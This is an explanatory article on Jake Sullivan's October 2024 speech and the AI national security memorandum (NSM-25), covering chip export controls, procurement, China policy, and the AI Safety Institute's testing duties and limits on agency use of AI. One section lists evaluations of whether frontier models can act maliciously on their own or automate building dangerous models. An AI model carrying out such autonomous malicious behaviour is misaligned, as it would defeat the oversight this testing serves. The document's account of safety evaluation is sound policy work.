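# Jake Sullivan's October 2024 speech on AI and national security

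## The speaker, the setting and US AI policy up to October 2024

On 24 October 2024, Jake Sullivan, National Security Advisor to President Joe Biden, spoke to military officers and civilian officials at the National War College, part of National Defense University in Washington, D.C. He announced that Biden had signed the first US National Security Memorandum on artificial intelligence. Biden used it to order military, diplomatic and intelligence agencies to adopt advanced AI faster, within limits. Sullivan argued that American companies led the world in AI but that the government could squander that lead by adopting their systems too slowly.

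### The adviser and his audience

The National Security Advisor works in the White House, counsels the president on foreign and military affairs and oversees the staff of the National Security Council (NSC), which Congress created in 1947. In a January 2025 memorandum, the White House called the council the president's "principal means for coordinating" the departments on security policy. Tradition, the president's preferences and the personalities around him shape much of the advisor's job, according to the White House Transition Project (2024), a group of scholars who prepare material for incoming administrations. The Senate does not confirm the advisor, and Congress has little oversight of the NSC beyond its annual budget, according to the Congressional Research Service.

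The national security adviser can be very influential without commanding troops or running a department. Sullivan could coordinate a policy on AI and argue for it, but other people would have to buy the software, clear it for classified networks and train their staff on it. His subjects ranged well beyond the military. The day before the speech, Sullivan, aged 47, talked about economic policy at the Brookings think tank, according to its transcript of *Jake Sullivan on the US International Economic Agenda* (2024).

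The National Defense University is the Defense Department's group of senior colleges. One of them, the National War College, runs a ten-month course solely on national security strategy. Hartford and Tretler (2017), then the college's commandant and dean of faculty, wrote in *The National War College* that its purpose was to prepare people from the armed forces, the State Department and other agencies for high-level posts. Students work in seminars of no more than 13 and spend the year on a strategy for one real security problem. By 2017 the college had produced about 11,300 graduates, including three National Security Advisors (Colin Powell, Brent Scowcroft and James Jones) and 26 percent of the four-star officers then on active duty. A speaker there can expect some of the audience to hold senior posts in ten or fifteen years.

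Sullivan told the students that he had deliberately chosen them as his audience. He recalled a letter that General Dwight Eisenhower wrote a few months after the Second World War, proposing a college "to develop doctrine rather than to accept and follow prescribed doctrine". (Doctrine, in military usage, is the agreed guidance on how forces operate.) He said that earlier classes had developed strategies for carrying out containment, the Cold War policy of checking Soviet expansion. George Kennan, who shaped that policy, was the college's first deputy commandant for international affairs. Sullivan's other reason was that the students were rising leaders. He told them, "you will be charged with implementing it with no time to lose."

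### What a national security memorandum can do

A national security memorandum is a written order from the president to executive branch officials, and it binds them much as an executive order does. The Justice Department's *Legal Effectiveness of a Presidential Directive, as Compared to an Executive Order* (2000), written for the White House counsel, concludes that legal effect depends on the substance of the president's action rather than the form of the document. Both kinds of order stay in force, even under a new president, until a president acts again, unless their own text ends them sooner.

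Biden addressed the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), or NSM-25, to 26 officials, from the Vice President to the director of the Defense Intelligence Agency. Congress did not vote on the memorandum, and a president cannot use one to override a law or to spend money that Congress has not provided. Section 8 therefore makes NSM-25 subject to existing law and available funds. It also rules out any new right enforceable in court against the government, so no one could sue an agency solely for breaking the memorandum's rules.

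A later president can also cancel such an order without anyone else's approval. President Donald Trump did so on 5 June 2026. Section 3(f) of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) "rescinds and replaces" NSM-25 and its accompanying guidance.

### From chip controls to the executive order

The policy behind the memorandum began with hardware. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, given at a summit on emerging technology on 16 September 2022, Sullivan (2022) gave up a long-standing premise of US export controls, which limit the sale of sensitive goods abroad. Washington had used what he called a "sliding scale", under which it was enough to stay a couple of generations ahead of a competitor. He said this was no longer enough for some foundational technologies, and that the United States "must maintain as large of a lead as possible".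 His examples were advanced logic chips, which do the computing, and memory chips, which hold the data. The line was about the chips that AI runs on, though people often quote it as if it were about AI in general. Sullivan did also list AI among the computing technologies that mattered most.

Three weeks later, on 7 October 2022, the Commerce Department office that licenses exports announced new rules for China in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022). One part restricted sales of high-performance chips and of goods bound for Chinese supercomputers. The other was meant to stop China from making equivalent chips itself. Suppliers now needed a licence to send covered goods to any Chinese factory that produced

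- logic chips with the newer, non-planar transistor designs at 16 or 14 nanometres or below,
- DRAM, a computer's working memory, at 18 nanometres half-pitch or less, or
- NAND flash, used for storage, with 128 layers or more.

Officials would presume against granting a licence if the factory had a Chinese owner, and would decide case by case if it belonged to a multinational company. Americans also needed a licence to help develop or produce chips at such plants. The Bureau of Industry and Security justified these rules by pointing to China's use of the technology in weapons, military planning and surveillance. A year later, on 17 October 2023, it announced revised and stronger rules in *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023).

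Biden addressed the US government's own use of AI in Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023, which the Federal Register (2023) published two days later. Most of the order concerned civilian life. Section 4.8 covered AI in national security systems, which the rest of the order largely left out. These are the government computer systems used for intelligence, military and similar work, and they follow their own rules. The section called for a separate memorandum with two main parts. One would guide the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies in adopting AI, and would include specific risk-management practices for uses that might affect people's rights or safety. The other would direct action against foreign adversaries' use of AI.

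After the memorandum came out, a speaker at a conference of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, remarked that it and the executive order might have come from two different administrations. Ben Buchanan, Biden's special adviser on AI, replied that the same people had written both, and that anyone who saw a conflict was assuming that care slows a technology down. His reply appears in CSIS's *International AI Policy* (2024), the transcript of a talk on 9 December 2024. Section 4.8 of the order supports at least his claim that the two documents don't conflict, because it combined adoption and risk management in a single instruction a year before Sullivan argued that risk management would speed up adoption.

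### The AI Safety Institute

Two days after Biden signed the order, Vice President Kamala Harris announced the AI Safety Institute (AISI) at the AI Safety Summit in Britain, as reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *Biden-Harris Administration Launches US AI Safety Institute*. The institute would be part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. The Department of Commerce (2023) assigned it to lead the government's evaluation of the most advanced AI models, help develop standards for safety and testing, and provide places where researchers could study new risks.

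The institute got the access it needed to models through agreements with two leading developers, Anthropic and OpenAI. NIST announced these memoranda of understanding on 29 August 2024 in *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. Each company would give the institute access to its major new models before and after public release, and would work with it on research into how to measure a model's abilities and dangers. The institute also planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to the companies.

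That was eight weeks before Sullivan's speech. Officials later described NSM-25 as a "formal charter" for the institute, but the testing stayed voluntary. Buchanan said that "we have very little control over what companies put out in the United States."

### Drafting the memorandum

Section 4.8 of the executive order put the National Security Advisor and the White House Deputy Chief of Staff for Policy in charge of the drafting, so Sullivan was presenting a document whose preparation he had overseen. The two had 270 days, until 26 July 2024, to send Biden a proposal. Biden did not sign NSM-25 until 90 days after that date, but the deadline covered only the draft, and Buchanan maintained that the administration had completed every task in the order on time.

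A few details of the work are public. In June 2024 Maher Bitar, a senior member of the NSC staff, said that the memorandum would be "speaking to many audiences at once" and that part of it would stay secret. In September the White House chief of staff, the head of the National Economic Council and Sullivan met the chief executives of AI companies, along with chip companies, data-centre builders and electric utilities, to find out what was holding up construction. Buchanan called the meeting an early step in the memorandum's energy work, taken because "we knew it was coming".

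On 23 October, the evening before the speech, two senior officials briefed reporters anonymously on a White House conference call. They said the policy process had taken about a year, and they worried that China might spring a "strategic surprise" if US agencies failed to use American AI. They said most of NSM-25 would be public, together with a companion document, the Framework, on what agencies could and could not do with AI. A classified annex would deal mainly with threats from adversaries. The public can therefore read the part of the policy on the government's own conduct, but has only a bare description of the part on China and other rivals.

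The reporters asked about harms from AI. One asked whether the United States would support a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, given that AI was already helping to select targets in the Middle East. The officials pointed to existing Pentagon policy and to a political declaration on military AI that around 60 countries had joined, but did not say whether they would support a ban. Another reporter brought up new research on how often commercial AI tools give false answers and how much of Americans' personal data goes into them. The officials answered in more detail, saying that agencies would have to accredit each system before using it, start with pilot projects, and revise the Framework as problems appeared, while a group of government lawyers worked on new legal questions. A third reporter asked whether the administration would make the companies' voluntary safety promises binding. The officials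 suggested that this was a matter for Congress, and said NSM-25 was about "making commitments ourselves as a government".

### Intended readers and Cold War models

Bitar did not list his "many audiences", but four likely ones appear in CSIS's *The Biden Administration's National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*: federal agencies, American AI companies, allies and adversaries. The agencies were the obvious readers because the memorandum gave them orders. Companies could learn from it what the government would do for them and what it wanted in return. China would read it closely too, although the memorandum never names the country.

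The argument about allies is the most interesting of the four. CSIS notes that the 2022 chip controls reversed 25 years of US trade policy toward China, and that some allies thought the official reason, military use of the chips, did not justify so large a step. In this reading, NSM-25 finally stated the larger reason, that Washington regarded leadership in frontier AI (general-purpose systems near the best performance available at the time) as strategically critical in itself. That seems right, although the bureau's 2022 announcement did mention AI, quoting an official on China's ambition to lead the field by 2030. It did not explain why general-purpose AI should matter so much, and hardly anyone in government could have explained that then, before ChatGPT.

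Officials told CSIS that some of the first US strategy papers on nuclear weapons and space, written early in the Cold War, had directly inspired the memorandum. CSIS gives the example of NSC-68, the 1950 paper that recommended a huge build-up of nuclear and conventional arms in response to the Soviet nuclear programme. CSIS acknowledges that the comparison is loose, because the memorandum does not call for an arms build-up. Buchanan also had reservations, saying that he would not rank the memorandum with those papers, though he did put AI on a par with nuclear and space technology.

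He was more interested in how frontier AI differed from earlier technologies. The Defense Department had paid for nuclear weapons, radar, early microprocessors and the early internet, so officials understood those inventions and helped shape them. They had neither advantage with frontier AI. Buchanan called it the first revolutionary technology that the department had not funded. That slightly overstates the difference, since the department funded much of the AI research of the twentieth century, as both he and Sullivan acknowledged. NSM-25 states more carefully that the recent shift within AI "has occurred mostly outside of Government". The distinction between recent and earlier AI mattered inside the Pentagon, where, Buchanan said, people could truthfully reply that they had used AI for years. But they had mostly used systems trained for a single task. The new general-purpose models belonged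 to private companies, and the government had to work out how to adopt them.

When Sullivan spoke, the presidential election was 12 days away. Biden was not a candidate, and Trump had campaigned on a platform that promised to repeal Executive Order 14110, which had called for the memorandum. NSM-25 nevertheless set tasks with deadlines as late as April 2026 and required yearly progress reports for at least five years. Biden's term would end on 20 January 2025, two days before even the tasks with a 90-day limit were due.

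## Sullivan's case for faster adoption and a lead over China

Sullivan began by saying that AI differed from electricity, nuclear weapons, space flight and the internet in three ways. It was developing faster, its future was harder to predict, and private companies were leading it. For all three reasons, he argued, the government had to hurry.

### Speed, uncertainty and private companies

Sullivan used protein research to show how fast AI was advancing. A protein folds into a three-dimensional shape that determines its function in the cell. Up to 2018, he said, scientists had discovered the structures of about 150,000 proteins, sometimes after years of work with microscopes and X-rays. Then Google DeepMind showed that AI could predict a structure without laboratory work. By 2022, DeepMind had released predictions for almost every known protein, "hundreds of millions in all". Two weeks before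 the speech, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of DeepMind had won half of the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for this work, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *They cracked the code for proteins' amazing structures* (2024).

Sullivan's numbers need some correction. The main public archive held just over 180,000 measured structures when DeepMind's database opened in 2021, but they covered only about 55,000 distinct proteins, according to *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database*. His 150,000 therefore probably counts structures, not proteins. Callaway (2022), in *'The entire protein universe'*, reported that about 35 percent of DeepMind's 214 million predictions were as good as laboratory results and another 45 percent were good enough for many uses. That still leaves about 75 million predictions of laboratory quality, more than a thousand times the number of measured proteins, which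 is about the increase Sullivan's figures imply.

I think the example is a weaker guide to government work. DeepMind's system only predicts protein shapes, so we can't infer from its success how soon a general-purpose model will help an intelligence analyst or a supply officer. Sullivan went straight from the protein example to saying that an AI application in intelligence or warfare could look "fundamentally different six weeks from now".

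The second feature Sullivan named was uncertainty. Over four years he had asked scientists, company heads and civil society groups what to expect next, and they disagreed. Some thought that AI's abilities would keep growing exponentially, with each advance helping to produce the next, perhaps "well within this decade". Others thought that progress had levelled off, or soon would, and that the important work now was to apply existing AI. Sullivan did not take a side, but said the government had to prepare for the whole range of possibilities. NSM-25 leans toward continued growth, stating that the forces behind recent progress "show little sign of abating".

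Adoption matters whether AI progress slows or speeds up. If it slows, rivals can catch up with the best models, and the advantage goes to whoever uses them well. If it speeds up, an agency that takes two years to buy a system will receive one that is long out of date.

The third feature was private leadership, and Sullivan welcomed much of it. Taxpayers did not have to pay the full cost of training the models. American companies had given the country "a real national security lead" and were competing abroad with Chinese firms such as Huawei. The government still had to keep markets open, protect privacy and civil rights, and stop others from using AI against the country. The armed forces would benefit from the companies' lead only if they bought and used the companies' products.

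### How a country with the best AI could lose

The case for faster adoption was the centre of the speech. Sullivan said America had a meaningful advantage in AI, but "our lead is not guaranteed". He said rivals wanted to overtake American military and intelligence capabilities and were unlikely to observe the same principles. If they adopted AI faster, they could gain the advantage even with worse models. The United States could have the best team, he said, but "lose because we didn't put it on the field". AI might also erode advantages that the country had built over decades in other areas, such as space and undersea operations.

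Departing from his prepared text, Sullivan said that the United States had the world's best "latent capability" in AI and had to put it to use on the battlefield, in logistics and in intelligence. He said enterprising people in the armed services had so far done some of this work "in a patchwork way". Both remarks appear in DefenseScoop's *New White House directive prods DOD, intelligence agencies to move faster*.

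NSM-25 contains the same warning, but in section 3.1 the White House also warned that competitors might soon spend more on research than American developers could match without government help. In that case the United States would lose its lead in making AI, however quickly its agencies adopted the technology. The orders in NSM-25 therefore deal with both problems, and Sullivan described most of those orders in the speech.

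| Subject | Sullivan's account | Order in the public text | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visas | Streamline processing "wherever we can" for people in emerging technologies | The National Security Advisor convenes agencies to explore faster processing | 90 days |
| Chip supply | Agencies make sure supply chains are secure and free from foreign interference | Intelligence officials list weak points and likely threats; agencies reduce the risks | 180 days for the list |
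| Power | Add "tens or even hundreds of gigawatts" of clean power within a few years | The White House Chief of Staff's office coordinates work on permits and incentives | None |
| Research money | Congress should fund it | Agencies invest under existing powers and assess whether they need more | None |
| Espionage | Threats to the AI sector become a top-tier intelligence priority | Officials review intelligence priorities and recommend changes | 90 days |
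| Procurement | Use the most advanced systems just after companies develop them | A working group recommends changes to purchasing rules | 30 days to form, 210 to report |
| Shared computing | Agencies share computing resources | Defense and intelligence leaders issue guidance on sharing | None |

### Orders to keep the lead

On visas, the 90-day order required Sullivan's office to call a meeting where agencies would discuss using fewer "secure advisory opinions". McKenzie (2024) explained in *Biden Sets Priorities for Applications of AI to National Security* that these checks involve several agencies and can slow an application. In a standing order, the White House went further and told the State, Defense and Homeland Security departments to use "all available legal authorities" to bring in people with AI and chip skills quickly. A president cannot create more green cards by memorandum,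 so Sullivan asked Congress to offer more of them to science and engineering graduates.

The order on chips comes close to Sullivan's description, although reducing risks to a supply chain is a more modest aim than making it free from interference. He also praised the export controls on advanced chips and chipmaking tools as "decisive action", but they rest on separate Commerce Department rules, and the public text of NSM-25 contains no order on them. In the White House's *Background Press Call on the U.S. Approach* (2024), an official said that NSM-25 dealt with the controls only "at a high level", stressing that the government should maintain them and adapt them when others found ways around them.

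The goal and the order differed most in scale on electricity. CSIS put total US generating capacity at about 1,250 gigawatts and estimated that AI might use as much as 25 percent of the country's electricity if Sullivan's "hundreds of gigawatts" were added. (That seems to assume about 300 gigawatts, which would be closer to 20 percent of the enlarged grid.) Biden ordered his chief of staff's office to "coordinate" efforts to speed up construction, but set no target and provided no new money. CSIS read "coordinate" as an admission that Congress and state and local governments held much of the authority to act. Janet Egan wrote in CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2024), a set of comments by researchers at the Center for a New American Security, that delays in getting permits and electricity had already pushed some data-centre investment abroad, including to the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia.

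Sullivan directed his appeal for research money mostly at Congress. He said federal funding for non-defence research had fallen significantly that fiscal year, while China was raising its science and technology budget by 10 percent a year. Congress had also not yet funded the science part of the CHIPS and Science Act, the law that subsidises American chip factories. The most concrete step on research in NSM-25 concerned a pilot project that gives universities and other small users access to computing power and data for AI research. The White House wrote in a fact sheet, *Biden-Harris Administration Outlines Coordinated Approach to Harness Power of AI* (2024), that the memorandum "doubles down" on the project. In *The National Security Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence*, a collection of reactions from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Kyle Miller noted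 that it was unclear whether the project would get any new computing resources.

### The intelligence priority

The speech and the public text of NSM-25 differ most on espionage. Sullivan said that the memorandum "establishes" action against threats to the AI sector as a top-tier intelligence priority, and that this meant more money and more people. The White House fact sheet describes the priority more narrowly, as collecting intelligence on competitors' operations against the sector. Neither version is in the public text, which only orders a review that could lead to a top-tier ranking. The White House gave the NSC staff and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the intelligence agencies, 90 days to review the government's lists of intelligence priorities. They then had to recommend changes that would help agencies identify foreign threats to AI and chip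 companies.

The ranking is probably in the classified annex, but Sullivan may have been describing the result he expected from the review. Nobody outside the government can settle this from the published order, although McKenzie the next day attributed the phrase "top-tier intelligence priority" to the memorandum itself.

A smaller difference concerns help for companies. Sullivan said NSM-25 directed officials to give AI developers timely information about cyberattacks and spying. In the public text, the White House made "appropriate Government assistance" a general policy and told several agencies to publish guidance on known weaknesses in AI systems, but it did not specifically order anyone to warn a company about a threat.

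The worry about theft was reasonable. Frontier models take huge amounts of time, energy and money to build but are easy for thieves to store and move, as Bill Drexel pointed out in the CNAS comments. Chip companies were vulnerable too. In 2022 criminals broke into Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, and took design information and the usernames and passwords of more than 71,000 employees, according to a press report that CSIS cites. One order in NSM-25 addresses foreign buyers who could get such secrets legally. It requires the committee that reviews foreign investments to consider, where appropriate, whether a deal would give the buyer access to training methods or to a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

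### Buying and sharing AI systems

Sullivan wanted agencies to use the most advanced AI systems "just after they're developed", as many private companies did. Government purchasing rules made this difficult because they favour companies with experienced contracting teams. The White House gave the Defense Department and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence 30 days to set up a working group on buying AI. Within 210 days, the group had to recommend changes that would speed up purchases, make it easier for newcomers to compete and let agencies share what they bought, while keeping checks on safety. The recommendations would go to the council that maintains the federal purchasing rules. The council then had to "consider proposing" amendments, but had no deadline for doing so.

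The first formal product of this process was therefore advice, due on 22 May 2025, almost seven months after Sullivan said in his speech that AI systems were advancing every few months. A separate standing order told agencies to speed up the approval of AI for national security systems, which could help sooner. But while CSIS credited the White House with choosing the right obstacles to address, it noted that agencies had long known about them and struggled to remove them. Emelia Probasco of CSET wrote that licensing was still too slow and that too few service members had seen what generative AI could do for them.

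Sullivan wanted agencies to use general-purpose models, which cost much more to train and run than the older single-task systems, so it makes little sense for every agency to pay for its own. The White House told defence and intelligence leaders to issue guidance that would let several agencies use the same models and equipment, with controls on sensitive data. The chief AI officers of the main agencies also had to form a coordination group within 45 days and report within a year on consolidating their systems. The Energy Department had 180 days to start a pilot project on training and running frontier-scale models with AI and data spread over several sources.

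Sullivan also argued that safeguards would make adoption faster, because officials hesitate to use systems that they don't trust.

### China as rival and negotiating partner

Sullivan named China eight times in his prepared remarks, but when he warned that others might deploy AI faster, he referred only to "America's rivals" and "our competitors". The public text of NSM-25 likewise refers to "strategic competitors", "foreign actors" and "foreign states" and never names China, though the annex may.

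Sullivan wanted both to compete with China and to talk to it. Presidents Biden and Xi Jinping had agreed in November 2023 that their experts should discuss AI risks, and the two sides met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the NSC staff and Seth Center of the State Department led the American delegation, according to the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024). The Chinese side included officials from the foreign and science ministries, the internet regulator and a Communist Party foreign affairs office. The statement lists no defence ministry on either side, although military AI was an obvious source of danger between the two countries.

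*In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites 'misuse' of AI by China* (Keaten and Chan, 2024) compared the separate accounts that the two governments then published. Both described the talks as constructive and accepted that AI brought risks. The Americans said they had raised concerns about misuse of AI, including by China, but did not say what kind. The Chinese said they had taken "a stern stance" against American "restrictions and pressure" on their AI industry. Neither account mentioned a concrete agreement.

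Five months later Sullivan called Geneva an "initial conversation" and said the United States should always be willing to talk, to understand risks and correct misperceptions. In the same passage he accused China of using AI to repress its people, spread misinformation and undermine the security of the United States and its allies. NSM-25 has little on dialogue, but it gave the State Department 120 days to write a strategy on international rules for AI, which had to include guidance on "engaging with competitors". In May 2026 Trump and Xi agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

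### "Protect and promote"

Most countries are neither close allies nor rivals of the United States, and Sullivan wanted them to use American AI. He summed up the policy as "protect and promote", which meant keeping the most advanced technology from adversaries while helping everyone else adopt AI. China was building its own digital infrastructure and offering it abroad. Countries that chose the Chinese system would find switching later expensive and difficult, so the United States had to make a better offer early.

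He then previewed a policy on "AI diffusion", meaning the spread of AI chips, models and services to other countries. It would cover

- exports of the most advanced chips, the ones needed to develop frontier models,
- broad access to large amounts of less advanced computing power, for uses such as health, farming and manufacturing,
- partnerships between leading American AI companies and other countries, and
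- safety and security standards for those partnerships.

Sullivan left the details for later, but said the policy would give companies more certainty as they planned to invest hundreds of billions of dollars around the world. The policy was separate from NSM-25, in which the closest order is much narrower. In that order, the White House gave the Defense Department 150 days to study whether it could develop and share AI with selected allies.

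The two halves of the policy can work against each other. Geoffrey Gertz wrote in the CNAS comments that American limits on other countries' chip imports had already made several of them worry that Washington would decide alone who got advanced AI. Some had responded by trying to build their own, to depend less on American technology. Chinese technology also looks less risky to a country that fears the United States may cut off its supply of chips. Sullivan's energy goal adds another tension, since he wanted companies to build as much of their AI infrastructure as possible in the United States.

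### What the argument assumes about rivals

The claim that a slow adopter can waste a lead is true in principle. Whether the United States was in that position depends on how fast its rivals adopt AI. Paul Scharre of CNAS helped show why when he wrote that if the best American labs were only 18 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones, and the Pentagon was five to ten years behind the private sector, the American lead "doesn't amount to much".

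If US labs lead China's by two years and the Pentagon is five years behind the US labs, the Pentagon's AI is about three years behind the best in China. It then trails the Chinese military's AI only if that military takes less than three years to adopt Chinese AI. With a lead of 18 months and a Pentagon delay of ten years, it trails only if the Chinese military takes less than eight and a half years. Neither Scharre nor Sullivan gave a figure for the Chinese military's delay.

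Sullivan offered little evidence of how quickly Chinese units were putting AI to use. He spoke of China's "persistent quest to leapfrog" American capabilities, its theft, and its growing science budget, which are signs of ambition and effort rather than of adoption. He may have had classified evidence, but he did not mention any.

Some public research suggested otherwise. In June 2024 CSET published a study of 59 Chinese-language articles by military officers, defence engineers and academics. Many of the writers worried that the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, was behind the US military in developing and fielding AI, and they described some of the same obstacles that Americans complained about. But the articles dated from 2020 to 2022, so nearly all came before ChatGPT, and people who want a bigger budget have a reason to say their side is behind.

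Sullivan also assumed that frontier models would matter a great deal in war. Sam Bresnick, in the CSET collection, objected that NSM-25 did not specify any military uses for them. He saw clear possibilities in decision-making and logistics, but most were still unproven. Smaller models that run on drones and other equipment already had many uses, but the memorandum did not cover them. Bresnick still thought the administration was right to worry about AI that supports commanders' decisions. The PLA makes decisions slowly because it is highly centralised, and some Chinese experts hoped AI would solve the problem.

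Later evidence gives Sullivan more support. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul's *China's Military AI Wish List* (2026) examined thousands of requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024, a period that includes the speech. It found that the PLA was seeking AI for every domain of warfare, including tools to help choose targets. Many of the projects had short timelines, which allowed "fast-paced and relatively inexpensive experimentation", the same researchers wrote in an article summarised in Hvylya's *China's Defense AI Experiments Move Faster Than the Pentagon Can Procure*. In October 2025 the Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* reported that dozens of procurement documents from the previous six months had requested tools based on models from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, though that is a small number on a platform with about 25,000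 notices a day. By December 2025 the Pentagon was telling Congress that China had been catching up in generative AI, according to DefenseScoop's *New Pentagon report on China's military notes Beijing's progress on LLMs* (2025).

The procurement records make Sullivan's fear of fast Chinese deployment more plausible than the evidence in his speech did. But they mainly show what the PLA wanted to buy, and an army can order many cheap experiments without putting many into regular use.

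## Safety testing, limits on government use, and the reception of the memorandum

Sullivan (2024) argued that safeguards would help agencies adopt AI faster because "uncertainty breeds caution." He compared AI to the early railroads, where safety standards let trains run faster by bringing more certainty, confidence and compatibility.

A senior official gave a slightly different reason on the White House press call the evening before. The official said that agencies experiment less when law and policy don't make clear what they may do with AI than when they have "a clear path for use". CSIS added a motive that Sullivan had left out, which is that government employees worry about their careers, and some avoid AI for fear of breaking a rule they don't know about. A list of banned uses and a procedure for approving risky ones would reassure them.

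This is plausible, but Sullivan offered no evidence beyond the railroads, and the comparison fits only some safeguards. A train with better brakes can safely go faster. Realistic testing of an AI system is similar because it can expose faults for engineers to fix. A written assessment takes staff time and doesn't change the software, so it speeds adoption only if doubts about the system were delaying the agency more than the paperwork will. Caleb Withers of CNAS thought such doubts mattered a good deal. He wrote that national security agencies had an "understandably low tolerance" for the faults of frontier models, and that the models they used would be prime targets for attack.

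### The AI Safety Institute's duties

Sullivan wanted the government to test the most advanced AI systems before their release, but he mentioned AISI only once, saying it was learning from AI companies and experts "on a daily basis". In section 3.3 of NSM-25, the White House made AISI the government's main contact with private developers for voluntary safety testing, before and after a model's release. It also told the Commerce Department to build "an enduring capability" for the unclassified part of this work. Withers welcomed the permanence because many projects in Executive Order 14110 had been one-time efforts.

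By 22 April 2025, 180 days after Biden signed, AISI had to "pursue voluntary preliminary testing" of at least two frontier models before their release. It would check whether a model could

- help with offensive cyber operations,
- speed up the development of biological or chemical weapons,
- carry out malicious behaviour on its own, or
- automate the building and deployment of other models with these abilities.

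AISI could add other risks to the list. It would then share its findings and possible fixes with the developer and the National Security Advisor.

This was a light obligation. The testing was "subject to private sector cooperation", and AISI only had to "pursue" it, so it could comply even if every company refused. AISI also had no power to stop a release. If it or another agency found that a model could significantly harm public safety, AISI was to tell the developer and pass on any recommendations. Still, its August agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI made two models a realistic target.

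AISI also had 180 days to write guidance for developers on measuring dangerous abilities, preventing misuse (including harassment and impersonation) and checking that the preventive measures worked. Within the same period, it had to develop or recommend ways to measure models' general abilities in science, mathematics, coding and reasoning. By 21 July 2025, and each year after, it had to report to the president on its findings, whether any fixes had worked, and how good the testing methods were.

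Other agencies would test for nuclear and cyber risks. The Energy Department led on nuclear risk, mainly through the agency responsible for the country's nuclear weapons. It was to try to develop tests within 120 days, and by day 180 it had to be able to complete a first evaluation within 30 days of receiving a frontier model. It would test models as supplied and, where appropriate, after extra training that might make them more dangerous. The National Security Agency, which collects electronic intelligence and protects government networks, had 120 days to prepare classified tests of how much a model could help with cyberattacks.

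AISI would run the unclassified tests for chemical and biological dangers, and had 210 days to plan classified tests with the Energy and Homeland Security departments. The plan had to consider how to keep anyone from mistaking the tests for weapons development. Withers thought classified testing was necessary because governments hold much of the specialised data that can make a model more capable in these fields.

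The White House let agencies, rather than AISI, decide which AI systems to use for their own national security work. This separation makes sense because a model that poses little danger to the public may still be a poor tool for an intelligence analyst. But companies might miss the distinction, and Colin Shea-Blymyer of CSET warned that vendors might complain to AISI after a government purchaser dropped their products. He also found the division of roles between AISI and agencies such as the NSA unclear.

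### What agencies could and could not do

The rules for agencies' own use of AI are in the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024). They apply to AI in national security systems, while other federal uses come under a March 2024 memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office. As CSIS pointed out, the Framework covers AI of every kind, although NSM-25 deals mostly with frontier models. Agencies could not use AI with the intent or purpose to

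- target or track people based solely on their exercise of legal rights such as free speech,
- unlawfully suppress free speech or the right to a lawyer,
- unlawfully disadvantage people because of their ethnicity, sex, religion, disability or similar traits,
- infer a person's emotions without a lawful and justified reason,
- infer traits such as religion, ethnicity or sexual orientation from biometric data alone,
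- estimate casualties and collateral damage before a strike without rigorous testing and trained human oversight,
- make the final decision on a person's immigration status,
- circulate intelligence reports based solely on AI output without warning the reader, or
- remove humans from actions critical to a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons.

Some of these bans add little, because they forbid acts that were already unlawful. Others, such as the one on casualty estimates, allow a use once an agency meets certain conditions. Autonomous weapons stayed under a separate Pentagon directive.

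A use of AI is high-impact if the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision that could seriously affect security, rights or safety. The White House told agencies to presume that certain uses qualify, including real-time biometric tracking for military or police action and work on chemical, biological or nuclear materials that could become weapons. Immigration decisions are on both this list and the list of banned uses, so AI could influence such a decision but not make it.

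An agency might want software to search travel records and flag possible terrorists, so officers can decide whom to stop at the border. If the software is part of a national security system, the agency first checks it against the bans. Flagging people solely for attending political meetings would break the first ban, but flagging them for attendance combined with unusual travel might not. The agency must then treat the software as high-impact, because labelling someone a suspected terrorist can affect their liberty or ability to enter the country.

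Before using the software, the agency has to write down what it is for, how it might fail, where its data came from and why it would do better than the alternatives. If the benefits don't meaningfully outweigh the remaining risks, the agency should not use it. The agency then has to test the software in realistic conditions. Testing matters a great deal at this scale because software that wrongly flagged one traveller in a thousand would flag 1,000 innocent people in every million. The agency must also look for differences in accuracy between demographic groups and, where practicable, get an evaluation from someone who did not help develop the software. It has to train the officers not to rely on the software too much, and make clear who is accountable for their decisions. Once the software is running, the agency monitors it and lists it in a yearly inventory for the National Security Advisor.

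The White House required the agency to tell federal employees when AI contributed to a decision against them at work and, where practicable, to offer them a way to dispute it, but did not require it to tell travellers that AI had flagged them.

An agency's chief AI officer could waive some of these safeguards for a particular system for up to a year, and could then renew the waiver. The officer had to find in writing that the safeguard would increase risks to privacy, civil liberties or safety, unacceptably impede critical operations, or do exceptionally grave damage to national security. The officer could not delegate this power and had to report each waiver to the head of the department and the National Security Advisor within three days. Departments would publish the number of waivers every year.

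The chief AI officer was also supposed to promote AI, remove barriers to its use, enforce the safeguards, and either chair the agency's AI board or choose its chair. The White House even suggested the officer as a possible independent evaluator. The same official therefore has to decide which to prioritize when safety and speed conflict, though combining these duties makes sense if the two go together, as Sullivan argued.

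### Support and the problem of self-policing

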